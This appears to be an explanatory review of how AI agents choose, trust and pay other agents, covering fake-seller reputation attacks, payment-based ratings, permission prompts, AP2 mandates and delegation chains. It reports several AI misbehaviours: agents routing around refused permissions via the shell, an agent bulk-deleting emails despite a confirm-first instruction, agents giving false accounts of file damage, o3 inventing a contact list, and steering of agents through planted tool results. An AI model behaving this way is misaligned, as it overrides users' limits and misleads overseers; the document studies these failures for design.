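The buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. The deceiver took less than 5% of revenue with three false sellers and, depending on the buyers' model, 10–17% with nine. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the false sellers' reputations fell to 0.4–0.5, but Karten and colleagues report that buyers did not use this gap systematically.

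The result is mixed, though the paper treats it as a failure of the buyers. The deceiver controlled three-quarters of the sellers but got at most about a sixth of the revenue, so the buyers evidently avoided most of the bad cars. They did so partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten per round with three false sellers to six with nine, so honest sellers lost business too. The researchers ran each setting only three times.

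Karten and colleagues gave Gemini buyers a simple instruction to compare each price with the claimed quality, check the description against the seller's reputation and look for patterns across listings. With six false sellers, this cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%, and the buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The market's rules cause part of the remaining problem, because a new identity starts with a reputation of 0.8 and a buyer who trusts reputations will trust it.

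### Ratings drawn from payments

Payments are harder to fake than reviews, provided the money goes to someone outside the fraud. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments to rate sellers on x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web service as part of the request. These payments are public and usually settle in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

One method rates an unfamiliar seller by tracing past payments. It starts from sellers the buyer has already paid, finds those sellers' other customers, and then looks at whom else those customers have paid. Each payment link has a capacity equal to the money that passed along it. The unfamiliar seller's rating is the maximum flow, the largest amount that could pass from the buyer to that seller through the links without exceeding any link's capacity.

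Suppose the household-move agent once paid $5 to a route planner. A fraudster opens 100 false accounts, each of which pays the planner $1 and then "pays" $1,000 to the fraudster's own removal firm. A system that counts shared customers gives the firm 100 points. Another system rates the firm by how much money could flow to it from the agent along these links. The links from the planner to the false accounts can carry $100 in total, and those from the accounts to the firm can carry $100,000, but every path starts with the agent's own $5 link. The firm's rating is therefore at most 5, however many accounts the fraudster opens.

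This strict cap makes the rating secure but not very informative. Many sellers reach the same ceiling, and 78% of buyers in the evaluation saw ties. Ramji and colleagues therefore propose two looser versions, which in effect give each shared customer its own copy of the $5 link. In the example, both versions would rate the fraudulent firm at 100, because the limit becomes the $100 that the fraudster actually paid the planner instead of the $5 that the user's agent had spent there.

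The evaluation used 66 million x402 payments worth a total of $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. The researchers calculated ratings from 90 days of payments and checked which new seller each buyer paid next. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put a false seller at the top of the buyers' lists.

| Rating method | Ranked the buyer's next new seller first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of first place with the biggest buyer |
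|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | not given |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 |
| Separate copies of each link | 20.0% | $4,330 | $289 |
| Pooled copies of each link | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 |

The pooled version predicts about as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. That cost is $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. However, a fraudster would presumably start with the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612. Taking first place on that buyer's list would cost $291, or 2.3% of the buyer's spending.

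The test also measures whether buyers paid a seller, not whether they were satisfied. Half of all buyer–seller pairs had only one payment, and a buyer who paid once and got nothing looks the same in the data as one who was satisfied. The test covers only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, those who returned within 30 days and paid an established seller that was new to them, so the results may not hold for less active buyers.

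The security proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer has already paid. If the fraudster also runs the route planner and has sold the user's agent one honest $5 route, the false accounts' payments to the planner go back to the fraudster, who loses only transaction fees. The strict version still caps the removal firm's rating at what the buyer has spent with known sellers, but the looser versions let each false account add another 5, without limit. Fraudsters have long used small honest sales to build trust, so this is a serious weakness in the versions that predict best.

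All four researchers worked for Circle, which issues USDC, when they did the study. Circle benefits if agents come to rely on public payment records, most of which are for transfers of USDC. The paper also understates the competition from voluntary ratings under ERC-8004 by reporting fewer than 4,000 of them. It cites Xiong and colleagues, who counted about 155,000 across the three chains, 3,058 of them on Ethereum.

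### Limiting what an agent can lose

An agent can limit how much it pays sellers it barely knows instead of ranking them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) builds this limit into the payment itself. Each agent extends a certain amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust from payer to seller has enough unused capacity.

In one illustration, honest agents have two trust links, each worth 10, to a fraudster's group of accounts. The fraudster can create more accounts and set the trust among them to 1,000, but honest agents still can't have more than 20 at risk at once. Each payment reserves capacity along its route. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again and the buyer gains a direct trust link to the seller. If the buyer complains, the capacity is permanently lost.

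In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed at the fixed limit, while two systems based on total feedback allowed 10,000 times as much. The outcome follows from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies the rule correctly.

As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the limit caps losses at any one moment but not over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the capacity is restored and the seller can cheat again. The household-move agent might not learn for months, if ever, that it overpaid. A patient fraudster can also do honest work until the limit is high enough to be worth abusing.

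The safeguards also block some legitimate trade. On a network built from real Ethereum transactions, the system approved only half of 100 test payments under its most generous settings. Another 44 were impossible under any settings because the two parties had too little trust between them. Nearly all payments went through in a denser artificial network, so the system would work better in a mature market than in today's. Approving a simple payment costs an estimated 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is trivial for a removal deposit but several times the typical x402 payment of one cent.

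### What honest newcomers pay

Every defence against false identities also hinders honest newcomers, because a new firm and a fraudster's latest identity both have no history. In Anduin, a seller stays unrated until a customer it shares with the buyer has paid it. The evaluation also left out sellers with fewer than two customers. A new buyer sees no ratings at all, so Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with an approved list.

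AgentValve lets a new seller pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from one of a set of accounts that the system treats as honest from the start. A seller of one-cent data lookups could start for a few cents. A removal firm that wanted to take a £300 deposit on its first job would have to pay £300, unless it could build trust through smaller jobs. The fee deters fraudsters because they lose as much as they can initially steal, but an honest firm must also pay it before earning anything.

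For a large purchase such as a house move, escrow may be fairer. A third party holds the user's £300 until the van arrives, so the user needs less evidence about the firm's past. Ramji and colleagues reject escrow with paid evaluators for x402 because minimum charges of around $1 far exceed a one-cent payment, but that objection has little force when the payment is £300.

### Binding every agent to a legal person

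False identities would matter much less if every agent had a known owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that each agent in a market should have a permanent cryptographic identifier in a central directory. Before the agent could trade, the operator would have to link that identifier to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The rule would also cover agents that other agents create. The proposal is for a controlled market partly separated from the open internet, not for every agent online.

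Binding agents to their owners would let a review system count reviewers by owner, so that 45 accounts with one owner get one vote. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar change to ERC-8004. Binding would also stop owners from escaping a bad record by renaming their agents, and it would give a cheated customer someone to pursue. Tomašev and colleagues would add a deposit that an agent's owner forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds the agent malicious or negligent.

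How well this works depends on what counts as an owner. In many countries, registering a company is quick and cheap, so a fraudster could replace 45 accounts with 45 companies. Companies cost more than blockchain accounts, so there would be fewer false identities, but a determined fraudster could still afford several. To prevent this, the directory would have to identify the people behind each company, which would make the privacy problem worse.

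If an agent uses one permanent identifier to book a clinic, consult a lawyer and look for a flat after a separation, sellers can combine their records of it, and a single leak can attach the owner's name to all of them. Tomašev and colleagues also want a permanent log of agents' transactions and decisions, which would make such a leak more damaging. One remedy is to show sellers only that a verified owner exists and to release the name in a dispute. The household-move agent needs to know that someone is answerable for the deposit, but not the home address of Pennine's owner. The directory would still hold every name and would be an obvious target for thieves.

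Identity checks also exclude people. Some have no accepted documents, and others live in countries whose documents the operator can't verify. A student who publishes a free translation agent may not want to attach their legal name to every use of it. Checks make more sense when they get stricter as the stakes rise. ERC-8004 applies a similar principle to evidence of trust, with ratings for minor tasks and stronger forms of proof for valuable ones. On that basis, a removal firm should have to identify itself before taking £300, but the provider of a one-cent postcode lookup should not have to supply identity documents.

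Central control is the hardest objection to answer, because whoever can exclude fraudsters from a directory can also exclude anyone else. Tomašev and colleagues want agents that breach trust to lose their credentials and have their deposits frozen quickly and automatically. A mistaken decision could close an honest firm before anyone heard its appeal. If a large shop or AI developer ran the directory, it could also keep out rivals' agents, and Amazon has already gone to court to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant out of its shop. The researchers list capture of the infrastructure by one party as one of the problems regulators must handle. Several competing directories would reduce that risk, but a fraudster expelled from one could join another unless the directories shared records.

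### Standards for agent identity

Official standards are furthest along on proving control of a key or an address, which is identity in a narrow sense. In 2022 the World Wide Web Consortium approved a standard for Decentralized Identifiers, which holders control without a central registrar. Each identifier leads to a document with the holder's public keys and service addresses. The certificates behind secure websites show who controls a web domain. Xiong and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn how the other party behaves from either the identifier or the certificate. The signatures on A2A agent cards have the same limit.

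Industry work on reputation is less settled. Some developers have built their own fixes on top of ERC-8004. Helixa ignores the raw averages and calculates its own score for agents on Base, while another project restricts ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. These fixes apply only to the agents that use them. Xiong and colleagues want the standard itself to define units for each kind of score, use medians, limit each reviewer's influence and record whether a rating comes with proof of payment. They have not built or tested these changes.

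An agent's reputation on one blockchain also doesn't yet carry over to another. Only 629 of the agents in their data claimed to be registered on more than one blockchain, and nobody verifies such claims. For the 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were not significantly correlated. Registration has meanwhile kept growing quickly, and by October 2026 blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities, according to a count that Zhang and colleagues cite. If the pattern of the first months has held, most of these have no working service.

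## What users are shown and asked to approve

The household-move agent has chosen Pennine Removals and checked what it can about the firm, but the user can still have a say. The user could approve the booking when the agent asks, set limits before the search begins, let another model do the checking, or review a record afterwards and undo any mistakes.

| Arrangement | When the decision falls | What the user must understand | How it fails |
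|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Just before the action | What this action will do | The user clicks without reading, or can't tell from the request what will happen |
| Mandate set in advance | Before the task | Which future cases the limits will cover | The limits are too loose or too tight, or leave every case for later |
| Automated review | During the task, by a model | What the reviewer lets through, and when it is running | A bad action passes and the user never learns that there was a decision |
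| Record with a right to undo | After the action | What happened, and what is still reversible | The user notices too late, or the effect is permanent |

These arrangements can work together. An agent with a spending cap, for example, might also keep a log of everything it does.

### Permission settings in five commercial agents

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026) tried out the permission settings of five products: Anthropic's Claude chatbot, its desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's agent Codex, ChatGPT in chat mode, and ChatGPT in agent mode.

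Four of the five relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode requested approval for every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. But its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

Automated review was harder to see. The Claude chatbot has three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Even with "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. Users could prevent this only by disabling the tool. Codex has a separate switch for automated review, which is off by default, but turning it on affects every tool in the session. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within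 the app to revoke an old session's access to a folder.

Michael and Roesner could observe how the products behaved but not how they worked inside, and the settings may have changed since. They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers. Only six of these clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, while most of the commercial products make at least some attempt to offer this.

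### Whether users read and understand the prompts

Approval gives users control only if they read the request, understand it, can judge it, and can refuse it without the agent reaching the same result another way. The evidence on reading comes mainly from software practitioners, who should find these prompts easier than most people. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

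People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Practitioners seem to save their attention for the requests that matter. About 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected.

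Even a careful user may be unable to tell from a prompt what an action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt did not reveal what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

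These figures don't show how often user review fails, because people rarely file a report when a prompt has prevented damage. Many reports also had several causes, with the model's mistakes contributing to 168 and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218. The reports do show that prompts can fail both when there are many, because users are more likely to turn them off, and when there are few, because each unclear one matters more.

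### An experiment with three kinds of permission

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people judge an agent's requests when every prompt describes the action in plain language. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, the agent tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, post publicly that the user was travelling, and read private messages.

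One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules set by the user |
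|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who saw every action, clearly described, still approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 people accepted a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many real travellers would welcome, and nobody was spending real money. Excluding that call, the group's approval rate falls to 32%.

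The group that set its own rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because participants put off the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 ran because a participant approved them when prompted. Participants who would have refused may have chosen "never" and received no prompt, which would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if every action under an "allow" or "never" rule had counted as a refusal, this group would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

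Yan reports that user-written rules blocked less overreach than both other arrangements, but only the difference from approval of each action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule categories may also have been too broad, since a single rule for spending can't allow an airport ride and block a lounge pass. Broad categories don't explain the choices about private information. There, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only overreach. They couldn't know in advance that "never" would block nothing else, so keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent.

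The experiment reveals little about how automated review fails, because the reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions and the participants made the mistakes. A separate test of software built by Yan is more informative. The software uses a language model to sort tools into categories so that a user's rules can apply to them, and it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. The model relied on the tools' own metadata, so a dishonest supplier might be able to raise the failure rate with a misleading description.

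All three groups, including the one that blocked the least, reported a high degree of control. A company that asks users whether they feel in control will therefore learn little about whether its prompts protect them.

### Refusing and undoing

Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging a program. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the user believed it had worked around the refusals. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the user couldn't tell. Zhong and colleagues found clearer cases in 77 of their reports, where restrictions on an agent's built-in tools did not cover its shell, which runs typed commands. An agent that couldn't open a file with the built-in tool could print the same file with a command.

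If the user refuses Pennine, the household-move agent might still book Pennine through a comparison site, or hire another firm that passes the job to Pennine. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Here, that could be a "never pay this firm" button enforced by ordinary code in the payment software, although code that checks only the payee would miss a payment to another firm that passes the job to Pennine.

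A written instruction to the agent gives much weaker protection. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to "confirm before acting" on her inbox. The inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk.

Letting users undo actions avoids some of these problems, because they can judge the result instead of a prediction. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) and interrupted the user less.

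The record has to come from somewhere other than the agent. In the reports that described how the agent reacted to the damage, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing were wrong and 11% gave a false account. YoloFS records the changes itself. For a purchase, a bank statement and the firm's signed booking would serve the same purpose.

Undoing a purchase is also harder than undoing a file change, because a refund needs the seller's cooperation or someone who can compel it, while a file system can restore a deleted file without anyone else's cooperation. Still, 40% of the file reports with a known outcome involved permanent loss. Disclosure is permanent in both settings. If the household-move agent reveals the £1,500 cap to Pennine, the firm will still know it after the booking is cancelled.

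### Permission for a choice of counterpart

Nearly all of this research is about permission for actions such as deleting a file, sending a message or spending money. Participants in Yan's experiment could refuse the lounge pass but could not ask for a different seller. None of the studies described here tests whether people can judge an agent's choice of counterpart when asked to approve it. Michael and Roesner list attempts to promote an attacker's product among the threats that designers of permission systems should consider, which suggests that few designers have considered them.

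The two kinds of permission require different information. To decide whether an agent should delete a file, a user mainly needs to know what is in the file. To decide whether it should book Pennine, the user also needs to know which other firms could do the job and at what price. If the prompt describes only the Pennine booking, the user may not be able to judge the choice, however accurate the description is.

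In the closest study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data an assistant should share with various tools, in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. They built a system that predicts a person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. It might predict, for instance, that a user would give removal firms a postcode but not a phone number. The system was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time for high-confidence predictions.

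Predicting who may receive a phone number is still far from predicting which firm a user would choose. Such a system could also draw the wrong conclusions from repeated approvals, which Salerno and colleagues warn may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. If a tired user has approved the last ten firms without looking, the system may infer that the user doesn't care which firm the agent picks.

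### Two prompts for the same booking

The two prompts below are an illustration and do not come from a real product. The first resembles a request for permission to use a tool:

> Allow agent to run **payments.create** (amount: 300.00, currency: GBP)?
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Deny]

The user can't tell who will receive the money or what it buys. "Always allow" might cover every later payment, including payments to other firms. The second prompt covers the same step:

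> **Pay Pennine Removals a £300 deposit?**
>
> **Booking:** Leeds to Bristol on Friday 26 June, two-bedroom flat and piano, £1,150 in total.
>
> **Reason:** Cheapest of the three quotes that include insurance for the piano.
>
> **Rejected:** Aire Movers, £1,090, no piano insurance. Calder & Sons, £1,240, free cancellation until the day before. Ridgeway, £1,310. Two other firms did not reply.
>
> **Payment behind the recommendation:** The route planner suggested Pennine and receives £40 from it if you book.
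>
> **Undo:** Full refund until 19 June, none afterwards. Pennine already has your address and inventory.
>
> [Pay deposit] [Choose another firm] [Never use Pennine] [Stop]

With this information, a user who isn't sure of the moving date might pay £90 more for Calder's free cancellation. The agent could not have known to make that choice unless the user had told it the date was uncertain.

The firm's name, the price and the refund date in the prompt are easier to trust than the reason for the choice, because ordinary code can copy them from the booking, while the reason is only the agent's own account. An agent that picked Pennine because it replied first could give the same reason afterwards, so the prompt should link to the quotes and their arrival times. The £40 fee appears only if the route planner discloses it. If nobody has checked for a fee, the prompt should show "unknown", because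 "none" would falsely reassure the user.

The second prompt also takes longer to read. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of practitioners said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The agent should therefore save this much detail for steps such as the deposit, and should request quotes without asking for approval. No one has tested whether such a prompt would lead people to choose better firms.

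### How payment protocols record a user's authority

A click on "Pay deposit" is little use to Pennine or the user's bank unless they can verify it. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to make this possible. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a first version with intent, cart and payment mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces these with a Checkout Mandate, which shows the seller that the agent may make the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

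When the user is present, Pennine sends the agent a signed checkout with the booking details. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code, not a language model. The user sees the final booking there and approves it. The payment provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential. The agent then gives Pennine the credential and the Checkout Mandate, and Pennine checks that the mandate matches the booking it offered. A digital fingerprint of the checkout ties both mandates to that booking, so a later change to the price would be detectable.

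If the user will be absent when the agent makes a booking, they first approve "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished booking. These mandates include the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. After finding a booking, the agent signs the final mandates with its own key, and the seller and the payment companies check that the booking and the payment stay within the limits. According to Eco, a vendor, those limits can include a list of allowed merchants and acceptable items. A user could approve three removal firms in advance and let the agent choose among them.

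AP2 has several competitors, though some are designed to work together. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, names Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol. Verifiable Intent complements AP2 more than it competes with it. Google helped develop it, and The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes it as a tamper-proof, AP2-compatible log of the actions a user has authorised.

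The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys, now has both AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop them, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have also joined Rain, a stablecoin technology company, and about two dozen other firms in a separate effort to standardise authorisation. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning standard because there probably won't be one.

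### What a signed mandate proves

A valid set of AP2 mandates is good evidence that the user, or an agent provider that the seller or payment company trusts, approved certain terms and that the purchase matched them. With the mandates, the user could prove a breach if Pennine charged £1,600 against a £1,500 limit, and Pennine could produce the mandate if the user later denied agreeing to a £1,150 booking. AP2 describes the records as evidence of what the user and each other party saw.

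Users can approve terms that don't match what they want. The agent writes the mandates after working out what the user wants, and the specification doesn't cover how it does this. Suppose the user asks for a firm that will move the piano, but the agent writes limits that cover only the price, the date and the two cities. The user signs without noticing the omission. Pennine then offers a booking without the piano, which passes every check because the signature is genuine and the booking meets the signed limits.

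An attacker can cause the same kind of mistake. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes how false catalogue data, tool results or messages from other agents can steer an agent before the user signs. The resulting mandate can be valid even though the user did not intend the purchase.

A mandate also proves nothing about the options the agent left out. Pennine can check that its own booking is within the limits, but not that its quote was the cheapest of the three with piano insurance, because it never sees the other two. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limits if they define a procedure for checking each one. A rule such as "no firm that paid for its recommendation" would therefore need someone who knows about the payment and has a reason to report it. The firm and the route planner both know about the £40 fee, but they lose the booking if they disclose it.

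## Safety and responsibility when agents choose other agents

The user chose the household-move agent, which chose a route planner. The route planner then delegated the parking permits to another agent. The user may not know the permit agent exists, but will still have a problem if the van can't park.

### Whether trust passes along a chain

When the user trusts the household-move agent and that agent trusts the planner, the user can trust the planner too only if the agent judges the planner by the user's standards, the planner's record covers this task, and the planner passes nothing on to others unseen. Any of these conditions can fail even if everyone is honest.

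The agent may judge by different standards than its user. Suppose it rates a route planner highly because the planner returns short routes in two seconds. The user mainly cares whether the van can stop close enough to the door to unload a piano, which the agent did not consider in its rating.

The planner's record may not cover the task. It could consist of 400 successful jobs, all for small vans full of boxes. Tomašev and colleagues warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work, so a perfect record may partly reflect the jobs the agent refused.

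The planner may also do its own part well but send the permit application to an agent that the household-move agent has never assessed. The planner's good record does not protect against that agent's mistakes, such as reserving a bay in the wrong street.

The paper distinguishes an agent's public reputation from trust, which is a private threshold that depends on the task. An agent can pass on a reputation unchanged, but each party has to decide whether that reputation is good enough. The planner may need little evidence before it buys a £40 permit, while the user would want much more before letting strangers carry a piano.

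### The reliability of a chain

Even when all three premises hold, the chance of an error grows with the number of selections. Suppose the move depends on choosing a planner, a permit agent and a removal firm, and each choice is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three choices are right in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Now add a check that catches 80% of bad selections and allows one retry. A selection ends well if it was right at first, or if it was wrong, the check caught it and the retry worked:

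0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972

Each selection is now right 97.2% of the time, so the chain succeeds about 92% of the time (0.972³). These figures assume that the check never rejects a good choice and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt.

Most of the remaining failures come from bad selections the check missed, so a better check helps more than another retry. Catching 95% of bad selections would raise the chain's success rate to 96%, while a second checked retry would raise it only to 93%. But some choices can't be checked in time. If nobody can tell whether the removal crew is careful until moving day, that selection's success rate stays at 90% and the chain's drops to 85%.

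### When agents share a model or a supplier

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a checker that shares a model with the agent it checks may approve the errors it should catch. The third row below assumes that such a checker catches only 30% of bad selections and that half the retries work. In the last row, all three selections fail on the same jobs.

| Arrangement | Each selection right | Whole chain right |
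|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no check | 90% | 73% |
| Independent errors, independent check and retry | 97.2% | 92% |
| Independent errors between selections, but each check and retry shares the selector's weaknesses | 91.5% | 77% |
| All selections fail on the same jobs, no check | 90% | 90% |

The last row shows that shared errors can make a chain succeed more often, because the failures fall on the same jobs. But a check from the same model then adds nothing, and many users fail at the same time. If every permit agent relies on one supplier with last year's parking rules, every household on an affected street gets the wrong permit, and trying another agent doesn't help.

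Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A record of who created the file, and from what evidence, would probably have helped more than another agent's opinion.

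Errors also matter more at the start of a chain. Reid and colleagues report that Barrak studied a sequence of planning, executing and reviewing agents and found that a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. For the household move, it makes sense to check the inventory before planning a route from it.

### Intelligent AI Delegation

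*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, proposes rules for such chains. It treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work. In the parking permit example, authority is permission to spend £40, responsibility is the duty to get the right permit, and accountability means answering for the fine if the permit is wrong. An orchestrator that hands over the £40 without settling who would answer for a fine has not fully delegated the task.

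Tomašev and colleagues base the level of oversight on how easily someone can verify the work and undo its effects. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it needs a trusted agent or labor-intensive supervision. Sending an email or a payment needs tighter control than drafting one, because the sender can't undo it.

Their main rule, "contract-first decomposition", lets an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise the agent must keep splitting the task until every part can be verified. But splitting adds steps, each of which can fail. With the figures above, a single selection that nobody can check succeeds 90% of the time, while three checkable parts all succeed 92% of the time and four only 89%. The rule helps only if the parts are easier than the whole or the checks are very good. Some work, such as carrying a piano carefully, can't be split into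 parts that software can verify.

The household-move agent also can't watch everyone further down the chain. The paper suggests that the planner monitor the permit agent and send the household-move agent a signed report on its work. The household-move agent then checks the planner's work and whether the planner verified the permit properly. A signature doesn't make the report true, so the paper suggests that a trusted third party certify the planner's monitoring.

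Accountability follows the same route. The planner is responsible to the household-move agent for the whole task, even when the permit agent is at fault, although the planner may seek compensation from the permit agent. In practice, the companies or people behind the agents make these claims against each other, since software has no money of its own to pay damages.

The paper also limits what an agent may pass on:

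- An agent gives its subcontractor only the permissions the subtask needs. The permit agent might be able to read one address and spend £40 with one council, but not see the rest of the move.
- Separate rules control which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent that is good at planning routes may be bad at judging other agents.
- If someone withdraws a permission, the withdrawal applies all the way down the chain.
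- At set points, called liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for fresh authority.

If a firebreak always ended in a request to the user, it would create another stream of approval prompts. The paper warns against putting people into a chain only to absorb blame for results they have no real control over. It also acknowledges that poorer users might get less protection because strong verification costs money, and proposes a minimum standard for everyone.

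All of this is a proposal. The paper reports no experiments, and no one has tested whether language-model agents would delegate more safely under the full set of rules. Its sample additions to MCP and A2A are illustrations, not working extensions. Some components are older. The permission tokens, for example, build on macaroons, a 2014 design in which each holder can add restrictions but not remove them. According to the paper, A2A doesn't require verification when an agent marks a task complete, and the payment protocol AP2 has no built-in way to hold money until someone has verified the work.

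### Agents from different organisations

An organisation can enforce such rules only on agents it controls. The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues, which Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, starts from this limit and sorts systems into three tiers according to the rules that all their agents share.

| Tier | In the household move | Who can enforce safeguards |
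|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One company runs the household-move agent, the planner and the permit agent | The company can change or stop all of them |
| Federated governance | The agents of several firms trade in a marketplace with agreed terms | Each firm controls its own agent; the marketplace can set message formats, keep shared logs and suspend agents |
| Open environment | The agent finds a removal firm's agent on the web | Each side controls only its own agent, and shared standards are voluntary |

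An organisation can change tiers without noticing. For example, a removal firm that builds a chatbot for human customers may assume it controls the whole system. When a customer sends an agent instead, the firm is dealing with software it has never tested and can't inspect. In 2026 AI laboratories also reported that agents had contacted outside systems or one another without authorisation.

The framework covers four tasks at each tier: tracing who caused an outcome, making sure agents have authority, keeping people able to intervene, and testing the system. An agent can exceed its authority even when every agent follows its instructions. In one example, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only when negotiations began, days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit.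 It would have stopped if it had checked again just before committing. Another company is now relying on the deal, so the buyer can't cancel it and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

Tracing a failure is also harder across organisations, because each one keeps its own records. The framework recommends a shared identity system and logs in which each participant signs the record of what its agents did. It also recommends testing all participants' agents together before deployment, since agents that behave safely alone can still fail as a group.

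In an open environment, an organisation can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions or join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation. Under the framework, it should treat every counterpart as untrusted in either case. The household-move agent could collect quotes from the open web but pay only through a marketplace with a dispute process.

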